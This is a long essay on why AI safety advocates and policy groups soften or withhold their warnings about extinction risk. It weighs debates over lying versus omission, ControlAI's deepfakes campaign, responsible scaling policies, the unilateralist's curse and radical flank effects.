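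The law makes it harder to raise money for lobbying. A group that wants to lobby without limit can register under section 501(c)(4), but then its donors can't deduct their gifts, and many foundations and employers' matching schemes can't give to it. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* puts the share of American giving that is closed to such groups at about 38 percent. Private foundations also may not earmark grants for lobbying, although they can support the general budget of a charity that does some. These rules make it just as hard to hire lobbyists for a group that asks for disclosure as for one that asks for a ban.

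### Retaliation

AI companies have a lot at stake and can retaliate against their critics. A small group that could not survive losing its contacts or facing a large legal bill might reasonably decide to avoid criticising them publicly.

Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, imagines how the industry could do this in Congress without running advertisements. Leading the Future, its main political fund, would phone congressional offices, mention its $100 million, and list the organisations it would prefer them not to talk to. Few voters care about the safety of the most advanced models, so most offices would have little reason to risk talking to those organisations. Groups that campaign on jobs or child safety, which voters do care about, might then stop inviting AI safety groups to their planning calls.

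Leicht was describing what the fund could do, and reported no such phone call. Even if the calls came, keeping quiet about extinction would not help much, because the organisations on his imagined list are there for opposing a moratorium on state AI laws.

Leicht recommends a deal in which Congress would pass safety rules for the most advanced models and, in exchange, override some state AI laws. He thinks the early negotiations must be private. Safety groups with allies to keep happy could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the deal. Their public position would then be tougher than their private one, the reverse of the usual gap, and they would be hiding their willingness to compromise from their own coalition.

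A more concrete case came in 2025, when OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI policy group, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for private messages about SB 53, a California bill on AI transparency. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk at the time. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case, and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk.

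Whatever the motive, a subpoena takes up a small organisation's time and adds to its legal fees. But SB 53 is a mild bill that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. If the company was retaliating, as Calvin believed, making a modest request did not protect Encode. The threat of retaliation is a good reason to keep careful records and find a lawyer, and sometimes to stay out of a particular dispute. It does little to justify staying silent about the risk or asking for less.

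### Doubt about the remedy

Some people who are frightened of AI don't ask for a halt because they aren't sure it would help. A badly designed halt might hold back the most careful companies while others caught up, or drive research into secret military programmes. It might also collapse after a few years, when developers would have much faster chips and could make up the lost progress dangerously fast.

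A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, who put the risk at about 25 percent, said they could not honestly tell people that AI development should stop without first saying what kind of stop people should want. At that level of risk, the commenter argued, a coalition to stop AI would make many possible worlds much worse. The commenter compared this to leftists in Iran confidently saying that the Shah's regime was ridiculous and should stop. In the commenter's view, the leftists were right in a sense, but the regime could end in so many different ways that it wasn't a good thing to say confidently.

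Some invented numbers show why the starting estimate of risk matters so much. Suppose a well-designed halt would cut a 25 percent risk to 10 percent, and a badly designed one would raise it to 35 percent. Asking for a halt then lowers the expected risk only if the chance of getting the good version is above 40 percent. If someone instead starts at 90 percent, and thinks a good halt would cut the risk to 60 percent and a bad one would raise it to 95 percent, a 15 percent chance of the good version is enough. The threshold is lower because a bad halt can add little to a risk that is already so high. Two advocates could therefore agree about how governments behave and how halts go wrong, and still make opposite requests in good faith.

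This is the best argument for a milder policy ask, but it doesn't justify staying silent about the danger. Someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of catastrophe can say so and also explain why a halt worries them.

Another reader replied that in practice many people leave out half of what they think. Privately they wish AI development would stop and find the present situation crazy, but they worry about advocating a harmful version of a stop. Outsiders hear from them that stopping is naive and that continuing with some safeguards is the better plan. The commenter who made the Iranian comparison agreed that this was an easy mistake, admitted to sometimes making it, and promised to say more consistently, "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this". The commenter still would not call the situation unacceptable by normal standards of risk management. They argued that no normal standard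 exists for the future of humanity, and that invoking one would be as silly as the US or Britain doing so when debating whether to join the Second World War.

### Backfire

The remaining reason to hold back is the fear that speaking plainly would make the danger worse. Unlike the other reasons, this one could in principle justify complete silence, because the warning itself would do the harm.

Its most serious version is about the race to build advanced AI. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that people who feared superintelligence inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading laboratories by spreading the belief that it is achievable and supremely powerful. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, sees a wider pattern of movements bringing about the opposite of what they want, which he calls pessimization. He counts AI safety as an example because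 many of the companies now racing came out of the AI safety community.

*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, a reply to Ngo, accepts much of this history but disagrees about its lesson. It argues that many people heard AI would be huge but missed the warning about the threat, and that some opportunists used talk of safety to raise money for their companies, both of which are familiar ways for a movement to fail. It also argues that the movement should be compared with whoever would have taken its place, who in its view would have been optimistic futurists who barely noticed the risk. Ngo answered in the comments that people should not rely on the concept of pessimization so heavily that it directly determines what they do.

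The argument that warnings fuel the race was stronger when few people had heard of superintelligence and a warning might reach someone with the money to build it. By 2026 the largest technology companies and the governments of the United States and China were already treating advanced AI as a prize, so one more think tank warning of the danger can hardly add much to the race. Segerie thinks the main failure now is to raise awareness without asking for anything. If a minister hears that superintelligence is coming and will be immensely powerful, but not what to do about it, building it first may seem the obvious response. The fear of fuelling the race is therefore a reason to be open about policy asks.

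Others fear that if the issue becomes associated with one American party, the other will reject it. Some advocates think this began with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on returning to office. But the order relied heavily on reporting requirements, so any damage it did came from pursuing mild measures through one party rather than from frank talk about extinction. Segerie cites a count showing that, by mid-2026, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats in Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. CAIP had tried to avoid the danger by cultivating offices in both parties, and its former employee pointed out that AI was going to enter party politics whether or not safety advocates took part.

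Leicht fears that a broad coalition would drop extinction risk, because groups that campaign on jobs or child safety have little reason to fight for a clause about the most advanced models if dropping it would get their bill passed. This counts against relying on a mass campaign, and against the proposal by some advocates of substitution to talk about more popular harms in the hope that protection against extinction will follow.

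Alarm could also push somebody towards violence. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 over an alleged threat from an activist, reportedly a senior member of the protest group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. This risk is a reason for groups to word their warnings carefully and condemn violence often, but the heads of AI companies have also warned of extinction, so one organisation's silence would not keep the idea from anyone.

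Finally, warnings can sound like advertising. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (AlgorithmWatch, 2026), Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophe to draw attention away from discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms. He compares this to tobacco companies' calls for more research into the harm they were causing, except that AI companies point to a bigger harm that hasn't happened yet. His evidence is mostly timing. Some executives called for a moratorium in March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and none of them observed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and praised the companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

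The executives' conduct looks self-serving, but their warning may still be true, and it may not have helped them. The final Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce systemic risks, a duty the companies would presumably have preferred to avoid. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that the executives saw how well the story worked than that they planned it together.

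Officials do react this way, however. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. When Segerie raised this with ministers' advisers, they asked him, "isn't it just hype?" He told them that Anthropic was very good at marketing and that the claims were somewhat inflated, but that the underlying trend was real. An adviser is more likely to believe this from someone who isn't paid by an AI company. People inside the companies therefore have reason to expect disbelief, and independent organisations have reason to warn of the danger themselves.

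## When leaving something out is dishonest

The harshest charge against cautious advocates is that they are liars. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (the "Gabe" of the byline) made it on 24 October 2023 in *Lying is cowardice not strategy*. Their argument runs as follows:

- Hiding a belief in a way that predictably leads people to believe something false is lying, whatever the motive.
- Many people in AI safety believe that in a saner world all progress towards AGI would already have stopped, but they don't say so publicly.
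- Their silence, along with their louder support for milder measures, leads outsiders to think the field sees an acceptable way to carry on.
- These people are therefore lying, and the wrong is serious because the matter is grave and because they do it to gain influence.

Most of the replies disputed either the word "lying" or the claim about what the accused believe.

### Lying, misleading and withholding

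On the usual philosophical definition, to lie is to tell someone something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, 2008). Someone who says nothing about halting AI has made no statement, so they are not lying. Silence counts as a statement only when it serves as an answer. For example, a prospective juror in California was guilty of perjury after he kept his hand down in response to questions and the court took this as a "no".

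Some scholars define lying broadly enough to include withholding information to deceive, and *Lying and omissions* (2018), a chapter in an Oxford handbook, treats half-truths as potentially just as dangerous as outright lies. But most people take "liar" to mean someone who says false things. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Leahy and Gabe could have written "mislead" instead, and that their loaded word left the other side arguing about the label.

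Their definition is also too broad. Daniel Filan gave the example of taking iron supplements once a week. If he doesn't mention this, people will wrongly assume that he doesn't take them, yet nobody would call him dishonest. He drew on Paul Grice, a philosopher who studied how listeners work out what speakers mean beyond what they say. Listeners assume that a speaker will mention whatever matters for the purpose at hand, so an omission misleads them only if they had reason to expect the missing fact.

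Alfour tried to clear this up in a follow-up post, where he defined a lie as any communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. He accepted that lies can be accidental or justified, and that people may lie to protect their private lives. He reserved "liar" for someone with a predictable pattern of misleading others. One reader asked who has to be able to predict the error, since listeners who could predict it would allow for it. Another pointed out that a president who keeps military hardware secret would count as a liar. The follow-up makes the original charge weaker than it sounded, because someone can lie in Alfour's sense without doing anything wrong.

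Still, advocates can't clear themselves just by showing that every sentence was true. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading someone is no better than lying to them, other things being equal, and that a person who feels the need to deceive might as well lie, except in some very special contexts. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, reconstructs the reasoning. On this reasoning, lying could be worse only because of its outcome, motive or method. The outcome and motive can be identical, and the difference in method matters about as much as whether a murderer used a gun or a dagger.

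Saul's argument covers people who set out to deceive, and many quiet advocates may not have done so. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Carson distinguishes deception (roughly, causing false beliefs on purpose) from withholding information. An advocate who doesn't tell an official that she supports a halt, because their meeting is about audits, is withholding information. If she leaves it out so that the official will think she is content with audits, she is trying to deceive him.

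Barber adds a category that fits much of the AI dispute. He calls speech dishonest when the speaker expresses something he knows to be untrue, whether outright or by hinting. In one of his examples, adapted from Grice, a professor who wants to keep a brilliant student out of academia writes a reference that praises only her English and her regular attendance. Every word may be true, but the professor implies that she is a poor philosopher, because readers expect a referee to mention any talent she has.

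A briefing called "The main risks from advanced AI" that covers only bioweapons and cyberattacks is dishonest if its author thinks an AI takeover is the main risk, even if every line is accurate. The same author could leave takeover out of a paper on AI and biosecurity without misleading anyone.

### Asking for $15 when you want $20

The Effective Altruism Forum reader also thought Leahy and Alfour were treating advocacy for a second-best policy as dishonest. The reader wrote that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more achievable, and that this isn't dishonest unless they misrepresent their preference for $20 elsewhere.

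This justifies the campaigner's choice of request, but Leahy and Alfour's main complaint was about concealment. The campaigner would be misleading people if she said $15 was enough to live on while believing it wasn't, or if a legislator asked whether she wanted more and she falsely said no.

The comparison with a wage campaign also makes AI advocates' omissions look a little more honest than they are. Anyone who hears a union ask for $15 assumes it would gladly take $20. A minister who hears a request for incident reporting has no similar reason to guess that the speaker would like to ban superintelligence or expects it to kill everyone. So an AI advocate has to say more than a wage campaigner does to leave the listener equally well informed.

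### What the accused believed

Leahy and Alfour's case also depends on many people in the field privately wanting AGI progress to stop. They had heard this in conversations, but they quoted nobody. Paul Christiano, the one person they singled out for staying silent, replied that he had never hidden his views. Eric Neyman, who worked with him at the Alignment Research Center, said their post gave very little evidence that he had. Neyman also argued that people should not accuse others of bad faith without strong evidence, because once you treat someone's words as calculated moves, you can no longer discuss anything with them. Neyman disclosed that he was defending a colleague, but his point about evidence still holds.

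Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that many of the accused did not hold the belief Leahy and Alfour described. A "pause" might mean that companies stop training larger models, or that all AI progress stops, including chips and software. Greenblatt thought many people doubted the value of the narrower pause because developers could catch up afterwards on faster chips. In his view, a sufficient pause would be closer to asking Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC to mostly shut down.

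He later gave some rough numbers, which he described as not well considered. He put the chance of doom at 35 percent overall, 25 percent if an executive order paused scaling in 2024, 5 percent if a good regulator was enforcing something like responsible scaling policies by law, and 3 percent if countries jointly paused all AI-related progress for at least ten years. These figures include any good news that the adoption of such policies would reveal about the world, so they overstate what the policies themselves would achieve.

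Someone with these numbers would prefer the worldwide stop by only two points, so they could sincerely put regulation first without hiding much about their policy views. But a 35 percent risk is appalling, and it would be important for them to say so. Greenblatt agreed that people and organisations should state their views on risk clearly.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic held something like the belief in question, and said so when challenged. He wrote that he would press a magic button that stopped all AGI progress for 50 years, but he still thought a generic pause would be bad government policy. These views are consistent because the button would work everywhere at once and nobody could cheat, which is not true of any law.

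The phrase "in a saner world" has the same difficulty. One reader suspected that many people opposed a pause because of conditions in this world, such as having competitors like Meta that might not stop. Someone with that view could agree with Leahy and Alfour's sentence and still think it a poor guide to what Congress should do.

Leahy and Alfour had some evidence that outsiders were drawing conclusions from the silence, because people kept telling them that most of the field disagreed with them about stopping. But if Greenblatt was right about his colleagues, those people were not badly misinformed. The accusation holds against anyone who wanted a halt and let others think otherwise, but the post does not show how many people did this.

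### Why the stakes matter

Leahy and Alfour argued that people should be honest even if they think honesty makes doom more likely. They said that deception has more unintended consequences than people expect, and that staff and outsiders copy what leaders do.

Alfour's follow-up made this harder to defend as a strict rule, because he allowed lying to a murderer who asks where your friend is. Misleading a minister is different, because the murderer wants the truth in order to do harm, while the advocate is seeking the minister's help and the minister will make worse decisions without the truth. An advocate might still think that misleading a minister to save the whole human race is at least as justified. Alfour answered that people who find a good reason to break the rule in their own case are usually wrong, which seems a sensible presumption, especially for people whose careers benefit from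 their silence.

He and Leahy had a weaker case when they called the silence "lying for personal gain". Joe Collman, who agreed with most of the post, called that section silly. Most people wouldn't call it personal gain to seek influence in order to give everyone a good future, and he thought overconfidence explained many of the cases well enough. Another reader replied that influence is still a gain for the person who gets it, since they will use it to promote their own idea of the good. That may be so, but gaining from an action doesn't show that the gain was the motive.

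Collman made the point about stakes more carefully. He insisted that failing to speak is different from explicitly lying, but thought people may have a duty to speak out when something is unusually important. This fits Grice's account, because listeners expect to be told about serious matters without asking. A patient whose doctor doesn't mention a tumour will conclude that there isn't one, but wouldn't be misled if the doctor forgot to mention a harmless mole.

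### "I do not know"

Eli Tyre, who had talked to people in AI policy jobs while helping to evaluate a grant, did not count it as a lie when advocates failed to volunteer their fear of an AI takeover, but he would if someone asked them directly and they implied that the risk was lower than they thought. He guessed that many of them might give such a misleading answer, though he had no specific evidence, and he advised anyone who might be tempted to do so to prepare an honest one in advance.

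Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, offered Jason Matheny's Senate testimony as a test of that definition, though he did not fully accept it. He summarised the question to Matheny as how concerned people should be about catastrophic risks from AI. The official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-25*, records a more complicated exchange. On 8 March 2023 the committee's chair, Gary Peters, ended the hearing by putting the same question to three witnesses. He mentioned the "apocalyptic, scary stories" that people tell about AGI, then asked what risks it poses, how likely it is in the near future, how fast the technology is moving, and when harder questions might arise.

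The first witness left the question of likelihood to her more technical colleagues and talked about the harm AI was already doing. The second, a computer scientist, said that AGI "does not keep me up at night". Matheny, speaking last, said "I do not know" and called it a really hard question. He then listed steps he thought important whether AGI was near or far, including third-party tests or audits and tracking where large amounts of computing power go.

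In a comment, Arthur Conmy read Matheny's answer as uncertainty about timing. Ben Pace replied that Matheny had a clear chance to disagree, because Peters had used the word "apocalyptic" and the other witnesses had more or less dismissed such risks. Pace concluded that Matheny had avoided the question, and he called this hiding rather than lying. Conmy then largely agreed that it looked like a deliberate choice not to discuss risk.

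Matheny had been willing to discuss frightening subjects earlier in the hearing. When Peters asked how concerned people should be about AI being used to find biotoxins or chemical weapons, Matheny said he was greatly concerned about countries with a history of biological weapons, and warned that AI could help them enhance pathogens, perhaps to target particular populations. The overview of his testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, likewise presents AI as a national security problem moving faster than government. A critic could see this as the familiar habit of talking about bioweapons instead of takeover, but someone who was worried about bioweapons and unsure about AGI would be just as likely to say it.

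Almost anyone could truthfully say "I do not know" about AGI. On Barber's definition, Matheny's final answer would be dishonest only if he had formed a view and meant the senators to think he hadn't. But it wasn't very informative, since it left out what the risks were. A witness who took the risk seriously, Tyre suggested, might say that forecasting is very difficult and he can't speak with confidence, but that his best guess is that the catastrophic concerns are credible, which would be much more informative while expressing just as much uncertainty.

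### The deepfakes campaign

ControlAI is an awkward case for Leahy and Alfour because it was close to them. In mid-October 2023, its website did not say who ran it. It later named Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as director. Neyman asked Leahy and Alfour to disclose any connection to the group, partly because he thought readers needed that context to understand their post. Filan replied that people might want to speak anonymously to avoid unfair blowback, and that he had understood the post well enough without the context.

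From December 2023 to June 2024, ControlAI campaigned for a ban on deepfakes, which it defined as realistic AI-generated voices, images or videos made without the subject's consent. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports that 64 UK legislators endorsed the policy, as did a coalition of organisations mostly from outside the AI risk field. The campaign's public page, *Deepfakes policy*, said that sexual deepfakes had increased by over 400 percent and deepfake fraud by 3,000 percent between 2022 and 2023.

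Miotti and Wasil (2024) set out the full proposal in *Combatting deepfakes*. AI developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable steps to stop people from making deepfakes with their models. Companies that supply computing power would have to monitor how customers used it. The executive summary warns of sexual imagery, fraud, misinformation, and threats to elections and national security, but does not mention extinction or loss of control.

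The argument about this campaign began in 2026, in the comments under Alfour's attack on policy groups that avoid talking about extinction. Habryka called the campaign misleading. He said it made deepfakes look like a much bigger problem than they are and relied on cherry-picked statistics, and he guessed that ControlAI's real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading. He said deepfakes make identity theft and non-consensual pornography much easier, most people find such pornography abhorrent, and the detailed arguments were in the report. He challenged Habryka to say which passages exaggerated. He also said ControlAI had talked about extinction alongside its other subjects, and had started with short campaigns to get its first funding.

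The statistics are typical campaign material. A 3,000 percent increase means 31 times as many cases, but the page doesn't give the starting number, so the rise could be from 10 to 310 or from 10,000 to 310,000. Habryka's guess about the motive is harder to assess. Miotti and Wasil argue for regulating AI as a technology as well as its uses, and a duty to monitor customers' computing would also be useful against other dangers. But someone who cared only about deepfakes might propose the same thing, since prosecuting millions of individual users is hopeless.

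In 2023, Leahy and Alfour condemned people in AI safety for stating other beliefs "more saliently" than the one that mattered most. ControlAI then spent six months campaigning about deepfakes, which looks bad by that standard. A legislator who read only the campaign's page would not have learned that the group feared extinction. ControlAI's defence is that anyone who looked the group up could have found out, since it had recently been driving a truck round Parliament Square with a warning about AI takeover. That defence would be stronger if staff had also told the 64 legislators in person, but neither side in the argument discussed whether they did. ControlAI has campaigned openly about superintelligence since March 2025.

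### What an adviser owes

The duty to volunteer information depends partly on the speaker's role. Webber (2023) notes that special contexts, such as having sworn to tell the whole truth, may change how lying compares with misleading. Yet American perjury law permits some misleading answers. Barber describes a Mr Bronston, who was asked under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months, which was true, but he had once had a personal account as well. The Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that a literally true answer was not perjury, however misleading, and that it was the lawyer's job to notice the evasion and press him.

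Barber finds the ruling peculiar and would require witnesses to be honest as well as literally truthful. The ruling makes some sense in a courtroom, where a trained opponent has time to ask again, but much less when an official takes advice on AI. The official has no one to cross-examine the adviser and often doesn't know enough to tell what is missing.

An adviser owes an official more candour than a campaigner does. The official knows that a campaigner has a cause, and can ask other people what the campaigner left out. But an official who asks an adviser which AI risks matter most is relying on the adviser's judgement. If the adviser thinks the answer is takeover but talks only about cyberattacks, the official gets worse advice and has no way of knowing it. Tyre was most troubled by advisers who think superintelligence could transform the world within a few years and don't tell the governments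 they advise.

The duty covers only what the official has asked for help with. Someone advising a hospital on buying software doesn't need to bring up extinction, and no adviser has to disclose what they learned in confidence. It is less clear whether the duty applies to think tanks, because the minister doesn't appoint them. But many think tanks ask to be heard as impartial experts, and those that do should accept the same obligations as an adviser.

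Tyre conceded that the people he was criticising knew government far better than he did and might be right that frankness would discredit them. He had heard second-hand of someone in Washington who lost standing by admitting to serious concern about superintelligence. An adviser can reasonably wait for a good moment to raise such a concern, but one who never finds a good moment is no longer doing the most important part of the job.

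### Saying both

Collman proposed a norm that organisations should state both what they would ideally like and what they are currently pushing for. Under this norm, the wage campaigner asks for $15 and says she would prefer $20. Outsiders can also check whether a group has complied without guessing at anyone's motives. Greenblatt also thought it would be good for people to state clear views on ideal policy.

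One objection is that there isn't room. Seth Herd, another commenter, thought advocates should say that the world obviously shouldn't be building AGI, but doubted that this should be their main point, because people speaking in public don't get many words. But an advocate can follow the norm briefly, for example by writing, "We would like an international ban on building superintelligence, because we think it could kill everyone. Today we ask only for mandatory incident reporting." Those 24 words would fit in a 300-word consultation response.

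Greenblatt's objection is more serious. He thought that working out which kind of pause would be better than well-run regulation was a hard technical problem, and that this was a major reason people don't announce a preference. Staff at many organisations would also disagree with each other. But an organisation can still give a minister useful information by saying that it would like some enforceable international slowdown but isn't sure what form it should take, or that its staff are divided.

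Hubinger feared a backlash. He thought scientists helped the climate cause by saying publicly that the danger was real, and that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy hurt it. He therefore wanted people to be open about catastrophic risk without having to call for a pause. Collman's norm wouldn't make anyone favour a pause who didn't already. But journalists and opponents could still report an ideal as a demand. They might say that someone who would stop AI only if every country stopped at once wants their own country to stop alone. Stating the conditions along with the ideal would help, though journalists can leave those out too.

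The norm also requires only candour about policy asks, so a group could follow it without ever mentioning extinction. Alfour goes further than Collman. He wants policy groups to mention extinction whenever they talk to politicians, and to start considering practical compromises only once all politicians have heard the warning. That would make the danger plain, but a group might have to give up the chance to work on a useful bill now.

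Collman accepted that there could be many situations where his norm would not apply, but he couldn't see why AI policy was one of them. He asked anyone who had an argument to share it with him, and offered to keep it private.

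## How one group's caution or bluntness affects the others

One possible argument against Collman's norm is that AI policy groups share a reputation, so a blunt group may damage the credibility that the others need. Critics of caution agree that the reputation is shared, but they think a cautious group protects itself in a way that harms those who speak plainly.

### What caution costs the rest

Suppose nine groups ask officials for incident reporting and a tenth asks for a halt. The nine keep their meetings, but the officials will probably see the tenth as a fringe group and may conclude that most experts are fairly calm. Leahy and Gabe complained in 2023 that cautious colleagues were "making it more costly for people who do say it to say it". They told people who felt stuck inside the Overton window that their own caution was setting its limits.

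Sensible groups could end up worse off this way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of ten groups gains 3 points of access by moderating its public position, but makes the other nine look more extreme, so that they lose 1 point each. If all ten moderate, each gains 3 points and loses 9.

| Groups that moderate | Score of each moderate group | Score of each blunt group |
|---|---|---|
| None | (none) | 0 |
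| One | +3 | −1 |
| Nine | −5 | −9 |
| All ten | −6 | (none) |

A group ends up 3 points better off by moderating, whatever the others do. But if all ten groups moderate, each ends up at minus 6, and each would have had 0 if they had all spoken bluntly. No group can fix this alone, because a group that speaks bluntly while the others moderate does worst of all.

The conclusion depends on the size of the harm and the number of groups. In the example, each group's caution gains it 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the nine others, for a total harm of 9. If it took only 0.2 points from each, the total harm would be 1.8, all ten groups would finish at plus 1.2, and moderation would be good for everybody. With the original figures but only three groups, each would finish at plus 1.

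The example also assumes that each group counts only its own points. People trying to prevent a catastrophe should count everyone's, and with these numbers they would not moderate. In practice they may not notice the damage, because a group knows which meetings it has kept but doesn't see an official dismiss someone else for sounding extreme.

### Poisoning the well

When Eli Tyre asked people in AI policy jobs about newcomers to advocacy, almost all expressed some concern that the newcomers would discredit an idea for everyone who came after them.

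In his imaginary example, some enthusiastic young people get meetings with congressional staff and propose a licensing system for AI. They don't know which coalitions matter in Congress or what could pass. The staff are polite, then laugh about the meeting over drinks. Six months later, an established think tank brings a very similar proposal, but the staff already associate the idea with fools. Even an official who can see that the idea is good may avoid it because they know colleagues are laughing at it.

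If bluntness does this kind of harm, the signs in the ten-group example reverse. A blunt group might gain 3 points in press coverage and new members but reduce each other group's credibility by 1 point. If all ten are blunt, each ends at minus 6, so restraint becomes the cooperative choice.

Tyre thought the effect was real, because officials have too much to read, judge quickly and care a lot about who is behind a proposal. But the newcomers in his example fail because they are unprepared, and they might have failed just as badly if they had asked for incident reporting. The example therefore supports learning how Congress works before lobbying it much more strongly than it supports not mentioning extinction.

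Tyre suspected that policy people had come to see avoiding anything that sounds like science fiction as part of Washington etiquette. He guessed that the resulting pressure to conform was stopping the Overton window from moving. But at least one person he spoke to wanted a new advocacy group to deliberately avoid matching its message to that of the person's own organisation.

### The unilateralist's curse

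*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) also gives a mathematical argument for restraint. It considers cases where any one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Even if all the members care only about the common good, somebody will take the step too often, because the decision effectively falls to whoever is most optimistic about it. One of its examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how the bomb worked, and each had kept the secret. Then the staff of a magazine, the *Progressive*, who believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, worked out the mechanism and published it.

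In their model, a step has a true value V, and each of N people estimates V with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that a particular person wrongly takes a harmful step is 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − F(−V)^N. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, one person deciding alone takes the harmful step 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person takes it is about 50 percent with four people and 82 percent with ten.

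Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people offset this bias by becoming more reluctant to act alone. They could pool their reasoning first, or agree to follow a majority vote. Someone who can't consult the others could ask whether the step would still look good if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In one version of the model, where a step is as likely to be good as bad, a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate of its value above zero. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

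This advice is useful for a group planning something it can't undo, such as a campaign that might tie AI safety to one political party. If nine similar groups have considered the campaign and rejected it, the tenth should wonder whether it favors the campaign only because it has made the biggest mistake in judging it.

The argument applies much less well to a plain warning about extinction. The heads of the leading AI companies have already given that warning in public, whereas the hydrogen bomb's design was a secret.

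The curse can also work in the other direction, when any one member of a group can block an outcome. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld would release only if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused. If officials will act only when the experts seem to agree, one reassuring expert could likewise prevent action.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle makes things worse where people are already too reluctant to go against the majority. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. The two sides disagree about whether AI advocates are already too reluctant. Deferring to the majority is also difficult when people censor themselves, because nobody can be sure what the majority thinks.

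Each side can therefore claim to be the cooperative one. They disagree mainly about the factual question of whether mild requests harm the blunt groups more than blunt requests harm the mild groups.

### The "pragmatic middle ground"

In autumn 2023 this disagreement intensified over responsible scaling policies (RSPs). ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR, presented RSPs in its statement *Responsible Scaling Policies* as "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who think AI could be extremely dangerous and want measures like a moratorium, and people who think it is too early to worry about catastrophe.

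Dario Amodei went further on a podcast on 6 October, when he explained the first RSP, which Anthropic had just published. He described simply stopping, whether indefinitely or for a set period, as the most extreme version of one side's view, and said, "that extreme position doesn't make much sense to me either."

Leahy and Gabe said they kept running into this framing when they argued for a halt, and that everyone racing to build AGI used it against them. They hoped ARC and Open Philanthropy would instead jointly declare that all AGI progress should stop, which might encourage safety staff at the companies, and then their bosses, to say the same.

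Readers disagreed about how much ARC was to blame. One pointed out that Amodei's remark was not ARC's. Ryan Greenblatt argued that calling something a pragmatic middle ground doesn't imply that nothing is better. Collman replied that the phrase loosely suggested that a pause wasn't sensible, and that ARC had given no argument for this. He said that if the statement was the wrong place for an argument, ARC could easily have written that the question was complex and still open. Greenblatt then softened his claim, saying that the phrase doesn't *strongly* imply it. He agreed that ARC should have said the conclusion wasn't obvious, but did not think the error was huge.

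Another reader objected to the assumption that compromise is always sensible, arguing that someone facing a murderer doesn't negotiate over how many limbs to lose. It is also debatable which position was the extreme one. A pause was extreme by the standards of the companies and perhaps of Washington, but not by those of the public. In the week after a public letter called for a six-month pause in March 2023, YouGov found that 58 to 61 percent of American adults supported a pause on AI research, depending on the wording. Another organisation repeated the poll and found 51 percent support.

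*RSPs are pauses done right*, a post from the same autumn, criticised pause advocacy for having no coherent policy position. A commenter complained that it and similar posts from ARC and Anthropic seemed to tell readers to ignore people with stronger requests. The writer replied that the post was deliberately about how RSPs could succeed, and that it also listed ways they could fail.

ARC's phrase seems a minor fault to readers of policy documents, who see such phrases constantly. Amodei's remark was more damaging because he headed a company that would have had to stop, and he was telling listeners that the demand itself made little sense. Leahy and Gabe's account of the remark's effect is believable, though they were campaigning for a halt at the time and named none of the people who quoted it to them.

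By November 2026 these policies had become a normal part of the industry. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper that criticises the AI safety field over anti-Blackness, describes them as the frameworks that frontier developers publish, usually called RSPs or Frontier Safety Frameworks. When Anthropic published its policy in 2023, it wrote that "rapid iteration and course correction will almost certainly be necessary", and it has since rewritten the policy. Supporters can say that the middle ground produced something that lasted, while critics can say that it made further scaling respectable. Nobody knows whether a halt would have had a better chance without that middle ground.

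### Experiments on radical flanks

Researchers have studied radical flank effects in other movements. These are changes in support for moderate groups caused by more radical groups on the same side. The effect is positive if support rises because the radicals make the moderates look reasonable by contrast, and negative if it falls because the public holds the radicals' behavior against the moderates.

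The idea comes from a 1984 study of the American civil rights movement, which found that the presence of more radical Black organisations led white donors to give more to the moderate ones. But it is hard to establish cause and effect from history. For example, a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already winning.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem by running two online experiments. Participants read a description of one activist group, whose demands and tactics were each randomly assigned to be moderate or radical. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

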